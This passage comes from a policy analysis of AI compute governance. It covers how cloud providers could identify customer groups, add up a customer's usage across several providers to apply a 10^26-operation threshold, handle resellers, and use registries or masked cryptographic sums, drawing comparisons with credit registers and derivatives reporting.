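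For a compute tier, the customer is better placed to report a change in its group, because it knows about a takeover before anyone else. The contract could require notice within 30 days of any change and a new statement every year. P could also check the public registers when a customer passes 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, the early-warning levels that Egan and Heim suggest.

### Evidence on accuracy and cost

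The best-known test of whether firms check their customers looked at companies that set up other companies. Posing as consultants who wanted to form a company discreetly, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. They reported in 2012 that 48 percent of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens complied with international identification rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, and reminding firms of the rules didn't make them more likely to comply.

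The experiment recorded email replies rather than completed sales, and some firms might have asked for documents later. A cloud provider also has a longer relationship with a large customer than these firms have with someone buying a shell company. Still, the experiment suggests that firms may not ask just because they have a duty to, particularly when the answer could lose them a sale.

Public registers have had errors too. In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 children under two listed as controlling British companies. Britain began requiring identity checks for directors and controlling owners in November 2025, which should remove such entries. The checks confirm that a person exists, but not how much of the company that person owns.

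Checking names against a list of restricted companies misses unlisted subsidiaries, even when the list is accurate. BIS put the Chinese technology group Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023. Kharon, which sells ownership data, found tender records showing that an Inspur subsidiary that was not yet listed was still receiving chipmaking equipment from American, German and British companies as late as summer 2024. The Entity List didn't extend to separate subsidiaries at the time, so the sales may well have been legal. But a supplier that searched only for the subsidiary's name would have found no match and had no reason to investigate further.

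Estimates of the Affiliates Rule's reach count very different things. WireScreen, another data company, estimated in 2025 that the rule would cover roughly 20,000 Chinese companies, compared with about 1,300 on the Entity List itself. The government estimated 245 extra license applications a year, or about one for every 80 companies in WireScreen's estimate. Thomson Reuters' *BIS suspends 50% affiliate ownership rule for one year* (2025) reports that the government used the same figure for the savings from suspending the rule.

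The official time estimates are small too. BIS puts a license application at 29.7 minutes and a request to change or remove a listing at 15 hours. With 245 applications and the 35 requests a year that the bureau expected under the rule, the paperwork totals about 650 hours. These figures leave out searches that don't lead to an application, as nearly all would not. If 1,000 exporters each spent ten minutes on each of 500 foreign customers, the searches would take more than 83,000 hours.

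BIS answers that exporters should already be doing this work to comply with the Treasury's 50 percent rule. American cloud providers should be too, but the work covers only part of what a provider needs for a compute tier. To comply with sanctions, a provider needs to know whether blocked persons own at least half of Birch. Once it has ruled that out, it doesn't need to record who the owners are or look for Birch's sister companies, both of which a compute tier requires.

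### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a provider from penalties if it has taken certain steps, even if its conclusion is wrong. With one, providers would know in advance how much work was enough, and small ones wouldn't need a law firm to interpret each customer's contracts. Providers would also be less tempted to combine companies such as Alder and Dogwood whenever they were in doubt.

A fair objection to a safe harbor is that it rewards providers for not asking. If a signed form is enough, P has little reason to read it, since a false form protects P as well as a true one. The bank rule has some of this weakness, as does the export guidance, which lets a seller rely on the customer's word when nothing looks wrong. A seller that checks very little will rarely notice anything wrong. The guidance tries to limit this by warning companies not to "self-blind", and a deliberate policy of avoiding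 bad news usually counts against a company in an enforcement case. This helps with a provider that orders its staff not to ask, but not with one that never thought to ask.

The objection is strongest against a safe harbor that requires only a signature. Requiring a search as well would reward P for asking about affiliates. The rule could protect P only if it got a statement from a senior officer of each customer above 10^24 operations, naming every company tied to that customer by shares, votes, board appointments, consolidated accounts or a contract over computing. P would then have to search its own customer list for those names, look up the parent in a public register where one exists, and resolve any contradiction with its billing and login records. If Alder Labs named Birch, P would find Birch among its customers and count the two together at 7×10^25 operations. If Alder Labs left Birch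 out, P would still be protected, unless it had overlooked billing records showing that Alder Labs was paying Birch's bills.

The protection should cover only the time before P learns of a missed affiliate. P should then recalculate the group's total for the whole twelve months and start any checks that are due. The customer also needs a reason to tell the truth. Lying to a cloud provider may be only a breach of contract, so the rule would have to make false statements about affiliates an offense, as US export law does for false statements in export documents.

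## Adding up a customer's use of several cloud providers

Provider P supplied the Alder group with 7×10^25 operations, and provider Q supplied 6×10^25. Even if both providers have correctly identified the group's companies, each sees a customer below the threshold of 10^26. The group's total of 1.3×10^26 is above the threshold, but neither provider has a record of it.

If $k$ providers each compare their own records with a threshold $T$, a customer can use up to $kT$ without entering the tier at any of them. With five providers and a threshold of 10^26 operations a year, that is up to 5×10^26 operations a year.

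### Why customers use several clouds

Large AI developers routinely rent from more than one cloud. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had announced contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, among others. More is known about Anthropic's suppliers because it published a stock market prospectus in October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main clouds and reports deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that an amended filing shows Anthropic must pay its three main clouds a total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The commitments range from $44.9 billion for Microsoft to $121.3 billion for Google.

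Anthropic also has contracts with smaller suppliers. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year contract with a new company called Volta. Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic* reports a seven-year deal, but it is for ordinary processors, which add little to a count of operations.

Anthropic has good commercial reasons to use several clouds. According to Forlini, its software assigns each job to suitable chips at one of them, which keeps costs down and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. Splitting its work also wouldn't keep it out of a tier. One contract is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). At $2.25 per chip-hour and the rate in the H100 example, that buys about 4×10^26 operations a month, so Anthropic would reach the tier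 in about a week from its use of SpaceX alone.

The gap matters for smaller customers, whose total is above $T$ but no more than $kT$. Some of them may be splitting their work to avoid checks, which Kryś and colleagues expect to be hard to detect unless providers share information. If a rule adds up all of a customer's usage, nobody needs to establish why the customer uses more than one cloud.

Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that a well-chosen threshold would make splitting impractical. They expected each new generation of models to need roughly ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold was just above existing models, a customer would have to divide a next-generation run among more than ten providers to stay below it at each. That argument is weaker now that Kaplan has disclosed that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations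 to train. A run of 1.5×10^26 could be well worth hiding, and splitting it between two providers would be enough to hide it.

A customer could also plausibly find ten providers. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out AI chips and rated 84 of them. Many are small, but at the rate in the H100 example, a cloud with about 14,800 H100s can supply 10^26 operations in a year.

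### Asking the customer

The easiest remedy is for the customer to declare its total use. It already has all its bills, so it can add up its compute at every provider over the past twelve months and give each one the total when it signs a contract and every quarter after that. Alder would declare 1.3×10^26 operations to both P and Q, and both would start their checks. The Diffusion Rule relied on a similar certificate for its yearly chip allowance.

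A customer that doesn't want P to know how much it buys from Q could tell P only whether its total is above 10^26. P would then learn very little about Q's business.

The obvious risk is that a customer declares a false figure. P has no records from Q to check it against, so the rule has to rely mainly on the threat of a penalty. Honest customers can also get the total wrong if their providers convert chip-hours differently. Suppose Q calculated its 6×10^25 by assuming that the chips always ran at peak speed, while P assumed 34 percent of peak. On P's assumption, Q's figure would be only 2×10^25 and the total would be 9×10^25, below the threshold. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so the rule would need a standard conversion for each type.

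### Lower thresholds at each provider

A regulator could instead lower the threshold that each provider applies to its own records. If a customer has used two providers and its total is above 10^26, it must have used more than 5×10^25 at at least one of them. A threshold of 5×10^25 would therefore catch Alder at both P and Q without any exchange of information. The table shows what it would take to hide a total of 1.2×10^26.

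| Threshold at each provider | Fewest providers that could hide 1.2×10^26 | H100s that reach the threshold in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 | 14,800 |
| 5×10^25 | 3 | 7,400 |
| 10^25 | 12 | 1,480 |
| 10^24 | 120 | 148 |

Providers need only their own billing records to apply a lower threshold, but it catches many customers by mistake. A threshold of 5×10^25 would include a company that used 6×10^25 operations at one provider and none elsewhere, although its total is below 10^26. With a threshold of 10^24, a university with 150 busy chips would get the same checks as a frontier developer.

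It makes more sense to use a low threshold for reporting and keep the high one for checks. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a 2023 paper by Heim and Egan, recommended monitoring usage below the official threshold, partly to detect customers who were splitting their work. Someone would still have to combine the providers' reports.

### Reports to a central body

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that providers report large jobs to a central body. Each provider would check jobs against set thresholds for total operations, speed, and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three thresholds would count as training, and a job above one or two as possible training. The suggested threshold for total operations is 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 executive order,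 because several reported jobs may belong to one larger run.

The central body would receive the reports under customer identifiers instead of names. For each customer, it would add up the compute used by jobs that ran one after another and by jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. It would flag the customer for inspection if the total reached the legal threshold.

It would also flag customers renting enough chips to train a frontier model in less than three or four years. For a model trained with 10^26 operations and a three-year limit, that means about 4,900 H100s. Those chips perform 3.3×10^25 operations in a year, so this test would flag some customers at a third of the annual threshold used here.

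A body that only had to assign tiers could skip most of these steps. It would need each customer's daily total from each provider and a list of which customers form a group. It would add Alder's 7×10^25 from P to its 6×10^25 from Q, find that the total was above the threshold, and tell both providers the tier but not each other's figures. It would need daily totals because adding together each provider's highest twelve-month total for a quarter can overstate a customer's use. Suppose a customer that steadily uses 6×10^25 a year moves from P to Q on January 1. P's highest twelve-month total that quarter is about 6×10^25 and Q's is 1.5×10^25. The sum is 7.5×10^25, although the customer's actual twelve-month total stayed at 6×10^25.

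The 10^24 reporting level should also apply to a customer's total at a provider, not to each job. Otherwise, a hundred jobs just below that level would go unreported. Totals below 10^24 would still go unreported, but for a customer with ten providers these would add up to at most 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training, so the unreported amount would be small in their scheme.

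Their confidence is based on reasoning through scenarios rather than a trial with real records. No government or group of providers appears to have tried such a system on actual customers.

### An industry registry

Providers could set up a similar system without waiting for a law. Each member would send its customer totals to an independent registry, which would add them up and return each customer's tier. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies already exchange information with other firms to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. Seferis and Fist think providers may be willing to share key information before a regulator exists.

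A voluntary registry can't count the compute that non-members supply. If Q stayed out, the registry would show Alder at 7×10^25, and Q could advertise that it wasn't a member to customers who disliked being checked. A government can require every provider in its country to report, which is the main reason to prefer a public body or a registry with compulsory membership.

Members could also share a single check of a customer. If five clouds supply the same customer, the largest could verify who owns the customer and how it plans to use the compute, and the other four could rely on the result.

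### A sum that reveals only the total

Cryptography lets providers calculate a total without revealing their individual figures. Suppose P, Q and a third provider, R, want to know Alder's total in units of 10^25 operations. Their figures are 7, 6 and 0. Each pair of providers secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One of the two adds the mask to its figure, and the other subtracts it. P and Q draw 41, P and R draw 88, and Q and R draw 29.

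Each provider then sends its masked figure to a collector. All the arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 136 becomes 36 and −6 becomes 94.

| Provider | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| P | 7 + 41 + 88 = 136 | 36 |
| Q | 6 − 41 + 29 = −6 | 94 |
| R | 0 − 88 − 29 = −117 | 83 |

The three numbers add up to 213, which becomes 13 on the circle. The masks cancel out, so the collector learns that Alder used 1.3×10^26 operations. It can't work out P's figure from the 36, because with random masks every number from 0 to 99 was equally likely, whatever P had supplied. The circle has to be larger than any possible total, since a real total of 113 would also appear as 13.

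R takes part although it has supplied nothing, because if only P and Q took part, P could subtract its own 7 from the total of 13 and learn Q's exact figure. Even with R, P still learns that the other two supplied 6 between them. The collector could reduce this leak by announcing only whether the total exceeds 10.

The method can fail if a provider drops out. Without R's number, the other two add up to 130, or 30 on the circle, which is meaningless. Practical systems therefore need a way to recover. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), which designs a market for sensitive data, has a related safeguard that releases a combined answer only if enough participants respond. A wrong figure is harder to handle. If Q enters 2 instead of 6, the collector gets 9 and cannot tell who made the mistake.

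The masks hide the amounts, but the providers still have to agree on whose usage they are adding up. If P enters its 7 under "Alder Holdings" and Q enters its 6 under "Cedar" and "Elm", no customer's total reaches 13. The providers need a shared identifier, such as the legal entity identifier of the group's top company.

Scrambling that code with a standard formula would do little to protect the customer's name, because the public list of codes is short enough that anyone could scramble every entry in seconds and look for a match. A secret key held by an outside body would make the scrambled codes safer. Providers would also have to enter a figure, usually zero, for every customer on a common list. Otherwise, P's participation would reveal that Alder is its client.

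I think a public body that sees the figures is the better choice within one country, because it can investigate errors. The masked sum is more attractive between countries that don't trust each other with their companies' records.

### When one cloud rents from another

Cloud providers also rent from each other. Microsoft, which runs a much larger cloud of its own, accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. If one provider rents chips from another and resells the capacity, the same operations appear in both companies' sales records.

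Suppose Sorrel, a reseller, rents 1.2×10^26 operations of compute from Q. It uses 10^25 itself and sells 7×10^25 to Thistle and 4×10^25 to Yarrow. Thistle also rents 5×10^25 directly from P. The table gives the totals in units of 10^25.

| Company | Adding every bill | Counting resold work toward the reseller | Counting it toward the final user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorrel | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Thistle | 12 | 5 | 12 |
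| Yarrow | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 17 | 17 |

The machines performed 1.7×10^26 operations in all. Adding every bill gives 2.8×10^26 because it counts the resold work twice. Counting resold work toward the reseller gives the right industry total but wrongly puts Sorrel in the tier instead of Thistle, the heaviest user.

A compute tier should count each operation once, toward the last company in the chain that rents the capacity and decides what to run on it. A reseller's own usage is then

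$$x_i=m_i+b_i-s_i$$

where $m_i$ is the work done on its own machines for itself or for customers, $b_i$ is what it bought from other providers and $s_i$ is what it sold. For Sorrel this is 0 + 12 − 11 = 1. Every purchase is also somebody's sale, so a central body that receives reports from both sides can compare them.

The rule should let a reseller subtract only sales to customers it has identified. If Sorrel named Yarrow but not Thistle, its total would be 8 instead of 1. Sorrel may reasonably not want to show its customer list to Q, which could try to win those customers. Sorrel could send the list to the central body instead.

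Someone who buys answers from a chatbot isn't renting computing capacity under this rule. The chain ends at the company that runs the model.

### The January 2026 lists of remote users

One US rule already requires exporters to give a central office the names of some cloud users. Under the January 2026 chip rule, an exporter applying for case-by-case review of sales to China or Macau must list the intended cloud users with ties to any of eight countries and territories. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporter must get this information from the company receiving the chips or from another party that knows about the users. Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026) explains that the recipient is typically the importing customer or a distributor. The duty to name users therefore extends beyond the first buyer, as it would have to in a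 resale chain like Sorrel's.

The lists could help with aggregation because one agency receives them all. If two Chinese data centers each imported 5,000 H200s and named the same company as a user, the bureau would know that the company might have access to up to 10,000 chips, or 158 million TPP.

But the lists don't show amounts, so the company might rent ten chips at each site or all 5,000. They also cover only the users intended at the time of the application, and leave out users without ties to the eight places. The favorable policy applies only to exports from the United States. Baker McKenzie notes that shipments of the same chips from other countries still face a presumption of denial. The bureau expected only 100 extra applications a year.

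To calculate totals, the bureau would need each user's registration number and contracted capacity, with updates when either changed. It could probably require these as conditions of a license. The rule also bars a cloud company using the chips from transferring the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the license, unless the bureau agrees, so such companies already have a reason to keep track of their users. A tier for American customers would need a separate legal basis, because domestic rentals don't involve an export license.

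### What lenders and derivatives traders report

Banks have a similar problem when a customer borrows from several of them. Italy's central bank runs a credit register to address this. Banks report customers who owe them €30,000 or more, and each month the central bank tells every lender what each of its customers owes to all reporting lenders combined, without naming the other lenders. A compute register could work the same way, though it could return a tier instead of an amount.

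The files of private credit bureaus show how often such records can be wrong. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 26 percent of 1,001 consumers found at least one potentially important error in their credit reports. About 5 percent had errors serious enough that they might pay more for a loan. Many of the errors had nothing to do with matching records to the right person, but bureaus do sometimes combine the files of people with similar names.

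Trade repositories, which keep records of financial derivatives, are a closer parallel to resale. Since 2014, EU rules have generally required both sides of a trade to report it, and the repositories then try to pair the two reports. If the firms use different codes for the trade, the pairing fails and a regulator may count one trade twice. For years, European regulators kept finding millions of open trades without a matching report.

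Compute records should be easier to match than records of borrowers or trades, because large cloud customers are companies with registration numbers and there are far fewer of them. A mistake could still put a customer in the wrong tier. If a register treated two unrelated customers as one, and each had used 6×10^25 operations, both would appear to be above the threshold. Customers should therefore be able to see and correct their entries.

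### Confidentiality, competition and foreign providers

According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its chips but also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its computing needs. A register that told P how much Anthropic rented from Q would worsen this confidentiality problem. Returning only the customer's tier would reveal less, but a provider that had supplied 3×10^25 operations to a customer above 10^26 would still know that the customer had used more than 7×10^25 elsewhere.

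Companies already publish some of this information, but not enough to calculate a total. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, finds that Anthropic's two largest cloud deals appear in its suppliers' filings only as part of much larger figures.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that cloud providers' checks on customers conflict with privacy rules. It also describes large-scale monitoring of users' activities as legally and commercially doubtful. Both concerns are weaker for a register of yearly totals, because the register needs no code or content and deals almost entirely with companies. Names of individual owners would need more protection, but the central body doesn't need them once it has a group identifier.

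Competition law is a more serious obstacle to a registry run by the cloud providers. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft knew each other's sales to every customer, they could more easily divide the market or keep prices high. In 1969, the US Supreme Court ruled against box makers that had told each other the prices they charged particular customers. But in 1925 it had allowed cement makers to share information about contractors who ordered the full supply for one job from several of them at once. The cement makers were trying to prevent fraud, and a compute registry would have a similar purpose. The registry would be safest if it left out prices, used independent staff and was authorized by statute.

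Foreign providers are the hardest to include. If Q were in a country without a reporting law, an American body would see only P's 7×10^25. Heim and colleagues suggest that American clouds could report customers from allied countries to those customers' own governments, in return for some information. They also discuss making access to advanced chips depend on joining an oversight scheme. The January rule uses this kind of leverage by requiring users' names as a condition of a sale. Alder's own declaration could cover Q in any country, but it would be difficult to verify.

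A customer's own machines may not appear in any provider's records. According to Forlini, Anthropic plans to rely increasingly on data centers set up for its own use, with rent totaling $125.2 billion over five-year leases. Outside partners will manage these sites, so a law could make them report the capacity they lease to Anthropic. If a developer owned and ran all its data centers itself, only its own declaration or an inspection could add that computing to the total.
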